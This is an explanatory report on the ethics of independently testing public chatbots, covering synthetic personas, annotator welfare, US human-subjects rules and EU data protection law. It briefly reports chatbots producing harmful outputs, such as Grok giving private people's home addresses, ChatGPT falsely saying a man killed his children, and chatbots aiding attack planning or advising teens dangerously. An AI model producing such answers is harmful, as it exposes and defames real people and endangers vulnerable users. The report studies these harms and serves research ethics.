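# Ethics of Testing Public AI Chatbots: Synthetic Data, Aggregate Reporting and Protection from Re-identification

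## What an outside test of a public chatbot involves and whom it can harm

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer typed messages using a large language model, a program that learned from enormous amounts of writing how to continue a passage. Researchers, journalists and campaigners often test these services without the companies' help. In such a test, called an outside audit, they systematically send messages like those a user might write, collect the answers, and judge whether the answers are accurate, fair or safe. The ethics of outside audits concerns what testers owe to the people their work affects and to the company whose service they use.

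Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, define auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an entity, evaluating it and communicating the result. They distinguish audits of the company that builds a model, audits of the model before release, and audits of the products that run on it. An outside test of a chatbot falls into the last group and requires only the ability to send messages and read the replies. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, used only this access to test Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and found that it gave worse answers to prompts in minoritized dialects of English.

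Testers can reach most chatbots through the public interface, which is the website or app where ordinary users type, or through an API, a programming connection that lets software send prompts directly to a model. Companies put other components between the model and the user's screen. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, list hidden standing instructions (system prompts), safety filters and memory of earlier conversations among these components, and point out that someone who examines only the finished product sees the outcome but not how it came about. An API request can bypass some of the components, so the same prompt can get different answers by the two routes.

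Researchers do not always distinguish between access routes. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested whether six chatbots would write excuses for an abuser's digital abuse of a partner. They draw conclusions about what ordinary users encounter, but they sent every prompt through an API with no system prompt.

A prompt is a message that a tester or user sends to the chatbot. A synthetic prompt is one that a researcher or a model wrote for the test, rather than one taken from a real user. A persona is an invented user that the tester poses as, with attributes such as age and occupation. A transcript is the stored record of the prompts and answers in one conversation.

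### A study of 1,000 answers

Suppose a university team wants to know how chatbots answer people in personal trouble. The team tests five chatbots through their public interfaces. It writes 40 synthetic prompts, ten for each of four personas: a 15-year-old who has stopped eating lunch, a 34-year-old night-shift nurse in debt, a 58-year-old widower, and a 27-year-old woman whose former partner keeps turning up at her workplace. Chatbots vary their answers to the same prompt, so the team sends each prompt to each chatbot five times, always in a fresh chat. This produces 1,000 answers, 200 from each chatbot.

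Real audits are about the same size. Campaigners at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as three 13-year-olds, each with 20 set prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. Vilcarino (2025) reported that they collected 1,200 responses from ChatGPT. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six suicidal personas and kept 960 conversations of 20 turns each. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters scored more than 3,000 answers about the news.

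The work falls into six stages, and the people at risk change from one to the next.

| Stage | What the team does | Who can be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | Invents four personas and 40 prompts | Real users, if the team borrows their posts or chats |
| Opening accounts | Registers with five providers under invented identities | The provider, through deception and false data; researchers, if they break the terms of use |
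| Collecting answers | Sends 1,000 messages and stores the transcripts | People named in the answers; other users, if the traffic slows the service |
| Scoring | Has two annotators read and mark every answer | Annotators and researchers, through distressing text |
| Reporting | Publishes how often each chatbot gave a harmful output | Readers; people named in quotations; the provider, if the scores mislead |
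| Releasing data | Shares prompts, transcripts and scores | Anyone whom the transcripts name; anyone whom a reused answer could hurt |

In this report, a harmful output is an answer that could injure, mislead or demean people, or assist wrongdoing, if someone acted on it or repeated it.

### What can go wrong at each stage

Real posts make realistic prompts, and ready-made collections of them are easy to find. Harvey and colleagues examined one collection of tweets in African American English paired with "translations" into standard English, but rejected it because the pairs differed in formality and swearing as well as in dialect. They also note that people wrote such texts for purposes other than talking to a chatbot, which is an ethical problem as much as a technical one. A text can also be on the open web without its author having meant to publish it. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private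 user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 chats with Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, including some with medical and psychological questions.

A team can write test prompts without using real people's text. Lyu and colleagues combined five kinds of relationship with four kinds of abuse, four histories of consent and four degrees of resistance by the victim. They wrote each of the resulting 320 scenarios in five wordings, which gave 1,600 prompts per chatbot. The details came from the indicators in a European survey of violence against women, so no prompt was based on a real case.

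Opening test accounts affects the provider, because its records then include the troubles of invented people. Two hundred messages will hardly distort the data of a service with hundreds of millions of users. Wasted staff time may be the greater harm. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test in which the same campaigners, with CNN, opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and simulated the planning of school shootings and bombings on ten chatbots. If company staff review such chats, the time they spend on an invented attacker might be needed for a real one. Some teams deliberately keep their tests small. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of the data that chatbot websites leak, used two accounts opened for the purpose and a minimal number of prompts.

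A team testing a chatbot can't control whose information ends up in its data, because the answers may include people it never asked about. Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* reports a test in which journalists entered the names of 33 private individuals into Grok's free web version. Ten queries returned a correct and current home address. A dozen others returned addresses and personal details of somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names. Synthetic prompts can also expose real people, since an invented name may well belong to someone.

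An answer about a real person can also be false. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who received an answer stating that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. A team with such an answer among its 1,000 would be storing a serious false accusation against a living person, and might publish it.

Scoring a chatbot's answers can harm the people who read them. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) examine red-teamers, who provoke a model into harmful answers so that its makers can correct it. They gather reports of guilt, impaired sleep, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and compare the work with content moderation. They think role-play makes matters worse, because the tester helps to produce the text as well as reading it. Some of their evidence is indirect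 and comes from studies of soldiers and slaughterhouse workers. A virtual reality experiment is more closely related. Participants who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real, and showed weaker signs even when she communicated only in text. Pendse and colleagues also mention that red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positively about their tasks. This evidence justifies precautions, but it cannot be used to estimate how many annotators a given study will hurt.

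The Barcelona team briefed its annotators, scheduled breaks, and offered counselling and a way to opt out. To reduce the amount of reading, it had a trained classifier label about 85% of the answers, and people checked the rest. Liao and colleagues went further and had a language model, GPT-5.4, do the scoring. Their six outside experts reviewed the definitions in the scoring guide but did not re-score the transcripts. This exposes fewer people to distressing text, but it makes a systematic error by the model harder to notice. Such an error harms readers who trust the ranking, as well as the providers.

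Publishing the results can harm both readers and the provider. If a report quotes an answer that contains a method of self-harm, a reader could use it. An accurate number can also give a misleading impression of the provider's system. Liao and colleagues found at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5 and five or more in 10%. A headline that gave only the 46.7% figure would hide the fact that it was the least harmful system they tested.

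Releasing data can expose people the team will never meet to all the risks described earlier, and nobody can recall a file once others have copied it. Lyu and colleagues withhold their completed prompts and the harmful answers. They keep the raw outputs on restricted servers for five years, then delete them. Liao and colleagues limit their dataset to verified research use and include content warnings.

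### Four claims in one paragraph

Papers of this kind usually address ethics in a short statement near the end. The researchers state that they invented the prompts, used no personal data, report results only in aggregate (as counts, rates or summaries rather than individual conversations), and needed no review by an ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people. Lyu and colleagues, for example, used fictional scenarios that identify nobody and published statistics and paraphrases. Before they collected any data, the University of Barcelona's Bioethics Commission confirmed in writing that the study needed no review.

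The statement reads like a single assurance. Its parts concern different things, though, and each can be true while another is false.

A team's statement that it invented its prompts covers only what it sends to the chatbot. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, state that their work involved no real users and no sensitive or private data. But one of their nine tests contains original posts from AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The statement may be defensible because the posts are public, but people wrote them about their own lives, so the prompts are not all synthetic. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) also reports no real human participants, though its personas come from a public, de-identified collection of dialogues.

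The claim "We used no personal data" must be true of everything the team holds, including the chatbot's answers. Under European law, personal data is any information, true or false, relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If the nurse persona asks for help with her debts and the chatbot gives the name and mobile number of an actual adviser, the team now holds personal data even though the prompt was invented.

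"We report in aggregate" describes only what is published. A paper can print only percentages while the adviser's number is still stored on a laptop. Conversely, Liao and colleagues share whole conversations with approved researchers, but they built all of them from synthetic personas and report that the data identify nobody.

"No board review" can describe several different procedures. In Barcelona, a board answered in writing. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* reasons from general definitions that such studies are "typically considered exempt" and concludes that no review was required. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which drew on Reddit users and publicly listed chatbot characters, New York University's board looked at the plan and judged it exempt. Unlike research with no human subjects, exempt research is still research on people, but US rules free it from most requirements.

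The procedural claim also leaves out the annotators. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) states that its annotators are not human subjects and that their work does not reach its institution's threshold for review. They rated reworded policies and benchmark questions, so they faced little risk. But the same reasoning would also exempt from review the work of two people reading 1,000 answers about hunger, debt, grief and stalking. A team can look after its annotators even when no review requires it. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested the companion app Replika without recruiting participants, and still adopted trauma-informed practices for the research team.

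### Where the method comes from, and why outsiders use it

Researchers used invented people in tests before chatbots existed. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers matched résumés that differed in little except the applicant's name. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using the method on internet platforms. One of its five designs is the "sock puppet" audit, in which programs impersonate users, usually through false accounts. The use of personas to test chatbots comes directly from this design. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues) applied it to housing sites, and by 2021 the wider field was large enough for a systematic review, *Problematic Machine Behavior*.

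Sandvig and colleagues acknowledge the ethical problems with audit studies. These studies deceive innocent people and waste their time, and researchers cannot ask for consent because a landlord who knows of the test may behave differently. Sandvig and colleagues argue that scholars accepted these harms because the evidence about discrimination justified them, but that a minor research question does not. Their example is a Columbia business professor who wrote to New York restaurants in 2001 with a false story of food poisoning to study customer service. The owners of two dozen of the restaurants sued.

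A chatbot audit is easier to justify, since usually software reads the message and the party deceived is a company. It must still address a question that matters. Sandvig and colleagues expected legal trouble to make sock puppets impractical in many important cases and preferred to recruit human testers. Researchers have still used automated agents. Juneja and Lomidze, for example, used them on Replika because the company offers no public API for research.

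Chatbot providers have the best data on what real people ask, how often, and what the chatbot answers, but a provider whose system favours its own interests has little motive to publish that data. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of SABRE, a reservation system in which American Airlines favoured its own flights in the search results. Travel agents and competitors noticed the pattern, investigations followed, and the airline's president told Congress that the company had built the system to give its own flights preferential display. Harvey and colleagues add that independent auditors are better able to produce public reports, which people outside the company need to judge a system and hold its owner to account.

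Outside testers are independent, but they do not know how often a harm occurs in ordinary use. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the campaigners classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous. Those responses were to 60 prompts the campaigners had chosen, and only OpenAI's own records could show how many real 13-year-olds send anything similar.

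## When such a study counts as human-subjects research and when privacy law applies anyway

In the United States, the duty to send a study to an ethics board comes from the Common Rule, a regulation that about twenty federal departments and agencies share. Under this rule, a chatbot test needs review only if it is research and has at least one human subject. European data protection law instead applies to the handling of personal data. A team may therefore have no duty to consult a board but still have legal duties towards people whose details appear in its files.

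### The US test, step by step

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts or supports. It does not cover a newspaper or campaign group that pays for its own test. Many universities apply the same standards to all their researchers, so for academics the rule's definitions usually matter more than who funds the study.

*Definitions for purposes of this policy*, published by the Department of Health and Human Services, defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, that aims to produce or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A team that sends 1,000 prompts to learn how chatbots answer people in trouble plainly meets this definition, but an engineer who checks one product to fix it may not.

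HHS excludes journalism from the definition only when the work focuses directly on particular people, as in a biography or an exposé. In draft guidance from July 2018, HHS explains that a reporter may intend to damage someone's reputation, so a duty to minimise risks to that person would make no sense. The exclusion ends when the writer uses information about individuals to generalise about them or a group they belong to. A journalist's chatbot audit fits neither description well, because it generalises about software. This uncertainty rarely matters, since few news organisations use federal research money and invented prompts involve no human subject.

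A human subject is a living individual about whom the investigator obtains information in one of two ways. The first is through contact with the person, either by interaction, which includes any communication between investigator and subject, or by intervention, which includes changing the person's surroundings for the research. Information obtained through contact does not have to be private or identifiable, so people who answer an anonymous questionnaire are still human subjects.

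The other route requires no contact, but the information must be both private and identifiable. Information is private if it concerns behaviour that a person can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record. It is also private if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows or can readily find out whose it is. This route applies whether the investigator obtains the information or generates it.

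A study that passes through all these steps without finding a human subject is outside the Common Rule. Exempt research, which the University of Arizona's *Exempt Research* (2020) describes as very low in risk, is inside it. SSA's *Exempt research*, the Social Security Administration's copy of the provision, lists eight categories. Three of them matter for chatbot studies:

- surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour;
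- brief, harmless interventions with adults who agree in advance;
- secondary research, meaning new uses of information that somebody collected for another purpose.

Each exemption category has conditions, and some require a limited board review of privacy protections. A team can therefore lose an exemption by changing its plans. If an exemption depends on the team's promise not to contact the people in a set of chat logs, it no longer applies once the team writes to one of them.

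### Six cases

A test that sends a chatbot messages from an invented 15-year-old who has stopped eating lunch has no human subjects, because the persona is not a living individual and the messages go to software. The additional federal protections for children therefore do not apply, however distressing the subject. Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*. They took the five most common unmet needs from an earlier survey of young people with melanoma and turned each into a question from a patient with metastatic disease. Team members then typed the questions into the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini and collected 75 answers. The survey had human subjects, but the chatbot test used only its list of needs. A test could involve human subjects if a person wrote some of the replies.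 Some customer-service chatbots pass difficult conversations to an employee, and a team that recorded how the employee replied would be collecting information about a living person.

Suppose the team recruits real night-shift nurses to ask the chatbot about their own debts. The nurses are human subjects, even if nobody writes down a name, because the team obtains information about living people by interacting with them. The study might qualify for the exemption for harmless interventions, but only if the researchers have no reason to think that the volunteers will find the task offensive or embarrassing. A chat about household budgets could meet that condition, but one about being stalked by a former partner probably could not.

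A study with real 15-year-olds would need fuller review. The exemption for harmless interventions covers only adults, and the one for surveys and interviews covers children only in educational tests or when researchers observe public behaviour without taking part. Testers therefore have a practical as well as an ethical reason to use invented teenagers. Unlike volunteers who discuss their own lives, those who only type the team's scripted prompts are doing a research assistant's job, and the team learns about the chatbot rather than about them.

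Chat logs are harder to classify because their status depends on how the team got them. People who donate their conversations directly to the team are human subjects through that contact. For logs that already exist, it depends on whether they contain identifiable private information. The information is usually private, since most users tell a chatbot things for a specific purpose and do not expect publication. If the team can also readily tell who wrote it, the writers are human subjects. The study may still be exempt if the logs are publicly available, or if the team records the information without identifiers, contacts nobody and does not try to re-identify anyone.

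A study of leaked chat logs can meet the definition of human-subjects research and still be exempt. The Grok users whose chats appeared in search engines presumably expected privacy, so a board could find that they are human subjects. It could then exempt the study because the leak had made their chats public. That would settle the team's duty under the Common Rule, but the users would still have had no say in the matter.

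*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) shows how a company's own logs can reach publication without review. The researchers replaced names with codes, removed phone numbers and locations, and analysed real customers' transcripts under the platform's user agreement. They suggest that the exemption for secondary research may apply, but call the lack of board review a limitation. They also concede that accepting terms of service is not informed consent to research publication, and that the customers included elderly parents making financial decisions under emotional pressure. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI)* sets a strict rule for a comparable case, in which a teacher wants to study pupils' records. The study can skip review only if somebody outside the research team fully anonymises the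 records, and researchers cannot do this themselves with records that their job lets them see.

Institutions have differed on whether studying public Reddit posts is human-subjects research. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studied posts about teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots. The researchers' institution decided that this was not human-subjects research, because the material was public and the researchers had no contact with users. As the previous section described, New York University's board classed *Caught in a Mafia Romance* as exempt, which implies that it did have human subjects. Both decisions are defensible. A board can stop at the definition if it regards a public post as not private, or go on to the exemption for publicly available information if it gives more weight to what the poster expected. The material can still be harmful under either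 decision. The posts about teenagers included disclosures about self-harm, sexuality and suicide, possibly by minors, and the researchers treated them as sensitive and paraphrased quotations.

Research teams also disagree about whether paid annotators count as human subjects. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist on risks to participants and ethics approval. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), outside raters scored chatbot answers to fictional requests for advice. The researchers answered "yes" on the checklist. A departmental committee at Ben-Gurion University had approved the study, and the raters gave consent, could withdraw and earned £9 an hour. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* marks the same item "not applicable" because its annotators did work for hire. Under the conference's guidelines, "not applicable" means that a paper involves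 neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects.

The legal argument depends on the words "about whom". The team communicates with its annotators, but it may use their scores only to measure the chatbot. If it also studies why annotators disagree, or compares the ratings of men and women, it is studying them. Some teams avoid the question by rating the answers themselves. For *TherapyGym* (2026), a test of therapy chatbots, two coauthors who are licensed practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy annotated the answers, and the team concluded that it needed no further approval. Reading disturbing text is no safer for a coauthor than for a hired rater. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* used supervised graduate students as well as its own authors, and let them skip any dialogue or withdraw. That is a sensible precaution, though a student may find it hard to refuse a supervisor.

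The last case is asking a chatbot about a named private person, as when journalists gave Grok the names of 33 people. If a federally funded university repeated that test, the people would be alive and the information would identify them by design, so whether it counted as human-subjects research would depend on whether the information was private. An address in a public directory probably isn't private, but a diagnosis that someone disclosed only to a doctor is. A chatbot might also assemble scattered public facts into a new profile, in which case the team would arguably have generated private information. False answers are harder to classify. The invented story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had killed his sons identifies him, but it is doubtful whether a fabrication is "private information" in the HHS sense. Since the team can't know beforehand what the chatbot will say, it has good reason to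 consult a review board first. It could also ask colleagues to volunteer their own names, which would make them human subjects who had agreed to take part.

### When AI-written messages reach real people

In all six cases the team studies what a chatbot returns, whereas researchers at the University of Zurich studied how AI-written text affects people. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, to measure how often the comments persuaded anyone. The accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The users learned of the experiment only when the forum's moderators made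 it public in April 2025.

Under the US definitions, these users would have been human subjects, because the researchers communicated with them and analysed their responses. The exemption for harmless interventions could not have covered the study, because when researchers deceive people about the nature or purpose of the research, it applies only if the subjects agreed beforehand that they might be misled.

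A Zurich ethics committee had considered the project and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. A chatbot tester could also end up experimenting on people, for instance by posting a chatbot's advice in a support forum to see how readers react. A tester who poses as a widower in a bereavement forum, rather than in a private chat with a chatbot, deceives grieving people instead of a company, and they may reply with their own stories.

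### Who decides, and what papers report

Researchers have an interest in finding that their own study needs no review. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees the rules, acknowledges in its *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* that the regulations do not specify who may declare a study exempt. It recommends that investigators not be allowed to do so alone, because of the potential conflict of interest. Universities often make this recommendation a requirement. At Arizona, a designated board member decides, and under Ohio State University's *Exempt Research*, designated staff or board members do.

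These rules concern exemption. A team that decides its study involves no human subjects usually has no federal duty to ask anyone else, although it has the same conflict of interest. NC State offers a form that researchers who are unsure can use to request a "not human subjects" determination. This safeguard takes little effort and leaves the judgement to somebody who does not need the study to go ahead.

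Published ethics statements differ widely, even for very similar tests. *From knowledge to judgment* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 9,800 questions from China's nurse licensing examination. *Assessing Guideline Knowledge Alignment of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) asked two chatbots 38 questions about eye surgery through their web interfaces, three times each. *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions* (Madrid-García, Rosales-Rosado and colleagues, 2023) used 143 questions from a Spanish medical examination. None of the three studies recruited patients or used patient records.

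| Study | Who judged the answers | Who decided on review | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafarnia and colleagues | Doctors and medical students on the team | The team; the paper mentions no board decision | Not research on human participants |
| Zhan and colleagues | Answer key; researchers classified the errors | Hospital ethics committee | "Exemption status" |
| Lu and colleagues | Two ophthalmologists on the team | Institutional review board | "Exempt from ethical review" |
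| Madrid-García and colleagues | Six rheumatologists | Hospital ethics board | Board "not competent" to evaluate such studies |
| *TherapyGym* | Two therapists on the team | The team | No additional approval required |
| *When Empathy Misses the Goal* | Paid outside raters | Departmental ethics committee | Approved |

The Spanish board presumably meant that it lacked jurisdiction rather than expertise. Its stated reason was that such studies involve no human subjects, biological samples or personal data. This is the clearest of the four board outcomes in the table because it places the study outside the board's remit without implying approval.

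Zhan and colleagues report that their study involved no human participants, but also that the committee granted an exemption for human-subject research, which is a contradiction in US terms. Lu and colleagues similarly report an exemption because no humans were involved. Both teams worked in China, where the Common Rule does not bind a hospital and "exempt" may mean only that the committee need not look further. An international reader cannot tell which meaning applies. The team behind *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, also in China, apparently made the decision itself, which Arizona and Ohio State do not allow their researchers to do.

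Journals and conferences do not resolve the confusion. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expects authors to seek approval from an independent review body for research on people, but this leaves open whether a given chatbot test counts. The journal that published Jafarnia and colleagues accepted the team's own explanation. NeurIPS asks authors to state any approval they obtained, but recognises that procedures vary by institution and country. A useful ethics statement would name who made the decision, give the category in the terms of the relevant rules, and state whether the decision covered the annotators and any real people in the answers.

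### SACHRP's advice and the dispute over wider review

The most detailed official discussion of these definitions comes from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a group of experts who advise the head of HHS. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) addresses an argument that would remove many people from the rule's protection. Suppose a researcher collects identifiable photographs of faces from websites to study faces in general, with no interest in any particular person. One could argue that the information is not really "about" the people pictured, so they are not human subjects.

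SACHRP rejected this argument, noting that one could say the same of blood tests that laboratories collect to establish normal ranges. In its view, the drafters of the rule never meant boards to ask whether identifiable private information is "about" someone, and adding that question would complicate decisions on exemption without good reason. If a chatbot reveals a real person's medical history during an audit, the team therefore cannot dismiss the issue by saying that it studies chatbots and not patients. The reasoning applies less strongly to annotators, because SACHRP was discussing data that researchers gather about people, not the judgements of people they hire.

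More broadly, SACHRP found that the exemption for secondary research covers much AI work, although its drafters did not have such work in mind. Researchers can satisfy the exemption by removing names, but somebody may later combine datasets and identify people again. The line between public and private has also shifted, because people now have to share information online to take part in ordinary life. The committee concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses.

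Even full board review would leave some harms unexamined. When boards weigh risks, the regulations bar them from considering the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from the research. SACHRP expected most boards to read this as excluding harms to groups, such as profiling or the reinforcement of bias. The same limit affects chatbot audits. A reader who copies a dangerous answer from a paper, or a provider whose product suffers from a misleading score, is not a research subject, and a board that applies the rule strictly can do little to protect either of them.

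The committee urged the HHS secretary to re-examine what makes information identifiable, define public and private information more carefully, and find ways to consider the interests of affected groups. Neither HHS nor any review board has to follow this advice. The Common Rule already requires the agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" at least every four years, and in 2022 SACHRP described that review as overdue.

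Later official material discusses the question but adds no new rules. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) records a workshop at which speakers asked for guidance on which AI projects boards should review. When NC State listed federal guidance for its researchers in May 2025, the only item specifically about board review was SACHRP's advice. SSA's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* defines a human subject the same way as the HHS text. Universities have also written guidance, mostly about AI as a research tool. Under the University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies*, board applications have included questions about AI since May 2026, but these concern studies that already have human participants, so researchers testing a chatbot with invented prompts would not fill out that form.

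The workshop included arguments for and against wider review. Jessica Vitak of the University of Maryland observed that many AI projects can harm people without meeting the definition of human-subjects research. Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech thought boards probably interpret borderline cases inconsistently, as the two Reddit decisions suggest. Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind added that boards review surprisingly few of the AI projects that do have participants. If researchers often misjudge even the clear cases, there is little reason to leave borderline decisions to them alone.

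Eric Mah of the University of California, San Diego, however, warned of "mission creep" for boards that are already overburdened and may not understand the technology. Vitak herself thought that boards were ill prepared to recognise or prevent these harms. Wider review could also slow work that protects the public. Companies update chatbots often, so a test that waits months for approval may describe a version that no longer exists.

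There are strong objections to full review of every chatbot test, since a board would learn little from reading 40 invented prompts and could better use its time on studies with patients. These objections apply much less to a short screening by someone outside the team, who would ask whether the answers may name real people, who will read them and what the team will publish. Duke University's medical school sorts its clinical algorithms in this way and gives most attention to those with the highest risk. SACHRP also pointed to a scheme that requires researchers to consider the wider effects of their work before they receive funding. Either model could address harms that the Common Rule leaves out, without treating an invented persona as a patient.

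Canada's national policy, the *Tri-Council Policy Statement*, defines participants as people whose data, or whose responses to the researcher, are relevant to answering the research question. Someone who merely supplies information, such as an employee who explains a company's ordering policy, is not a participant. This definition is clearer about annotators than the US rule is. They are participants if the research question concerns how people rate, and probably not if it concerns the chatbot. For public posts, the need for review depends on whether the people concerned have a reasonable expectation of privacy. If they have none, the research needs no review at all, whereas a US board might class the same study as exempt. The policy also directs researchers to consult their board when in doubt.

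### Why European data protection law can still apply

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation processes personal data, whether or not the project needs ethics board review. Processing includes collecting, storing and deleting data. The regulation covers organisations established in the EU, wherever they do the processing, and some organisations outside the EU, including those that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

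Personal data must relate to an identified or identifiable living person. A person is identifiable if someone can single them out directly or indirectly, for instance by name, location, online identifier or a combination of personal characteristics. This depends on all the means that the organisation or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given factors such as cost and time.

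The GDPR's definition of personal data does not require information to be private, as the US test does. A home address listed in a public directory is still personal data, and so is a Reddit post under a traceable username. The researchers who studied teenagers' posts were not studying human subjects, according to their institution, but a European team with the same posts would have to comply with the GDPR. The invented accusation against Holmen is also personal data, even if it is not private information in the US sense. So are the annotators' names, bank details and individual scores, whether or not a review board regards annotators as participants. A prompt about an invented widower is normally not personal data, because it does not relate to a real person.

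A team that holds personal data needs a legal basis. That basis can be consent, but universities often rely on a task in the public interest, and other organisations on a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the person. Data about health, sexuality, religion or political opinion needs a further justification. This matters for chatbot studies because people discuss these subjects with chatbots.

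The GDPR relaxes several rules for scientific research. A team may reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it longer than would otherwise be lawful. If it did not get the data from the people concerned, it need not inform each of them where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. It can refuse a request for erasure that would seriously impair the research. In return, the team must have safeguards. It should hold no more data than it needs, replace names with codes where the research allows, and stop identifying people once the research can be done without it. Journalists have separate exemptions, which each member state writes for itself.

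Replacing names with codes is called pseudonymisation, and the EU's Court of Justice clarified its legal effect on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments. The SRB argued that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands.

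The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so there is no need to analyse its content or purpose. It also held that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people, while remaining personal for the sender. However, the duty to inform people about recipients arises when the organisation collects the data, and is judged from that organisation's position. The agency therefore had to disclose the transfer to Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

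In a chatbot study, then, a team that replaces its annotators' names with codes and keeps the key still holds personal data. A university that receives the coded comments might not, provided it cannot reasonably trace the writers. This is harder to show for Reddit posts, because a recipient may be able to find the account without the key by pasting a sentence into a search engine. The judgment also does not permit sharing files without warning, so a team that plans to pass comments to a partner should tell the annotators when it collects the comments.

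In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. Supporters want organisations that hold only coded data to have fewer obligations. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the EDPS urged legislators to reject the change, arguing that it goes beyond the court's judgment and would narrow the concept of personal data. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law. Until a new definition takes effect, research teams have to use the present one as the court has interpreted it.

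## Keeping real people's data out of prompts and stored answers

A team that holds no personal data has far fewer legal duties, and a leak of its files does less harm. Real people's data can get into those files through the testers' prompts or the chatbot's answers. The team fully controls its prompts but has very little control over the answers, so each needs its own precautions.

### Five ways to write a prompt

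Test prompts differ in how much they take from real people. The table starts with the kind that takes least.

| Test input | Where the words come from | Personal data that can slip in | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | The team fills a gap in a set sentence | A real name or case typed into the gap | Low; often reads like a survey |
| Expert-written vignette | A specialist invents a case | A patient or relative whom the writer remembers | Depends on the writer's experience |
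| Model-generated persona | A language model invents a user | Names from training text; a chance match with someone | Fluent but often stereotyped |
| Persona seeded from public dialogue | A model works from an existing dataset | Details of the original speaker | Situations that people may really have described |
| Rewritten real chat | A model rewords a user's message | The user's story in new words | Real subject matter; the style may be overdone |

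Templates expose the fewest people. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, made them by removing the topic from real prompts in public chat logs, which also removes most of what a user might have revealed. But templates seemed less realistic when three people ranked 120 sets of political prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. With 1 as the best rank, real prompts averaged 1.25, model-written prompts 1.26 and templates 1.53.

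The choice of method also changed the results. On a scale from −2 to +2, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini leaned 1.63 points towards urgency about climate change when neutral requests for information came from templates, but only 0.39 points when a model wrote them. Chalkidis attributes the difference mainly to the phrases that fill the gaps in the templates. For example, a question about "the appropriate policy response" to climate change already implies that the problem is serious.

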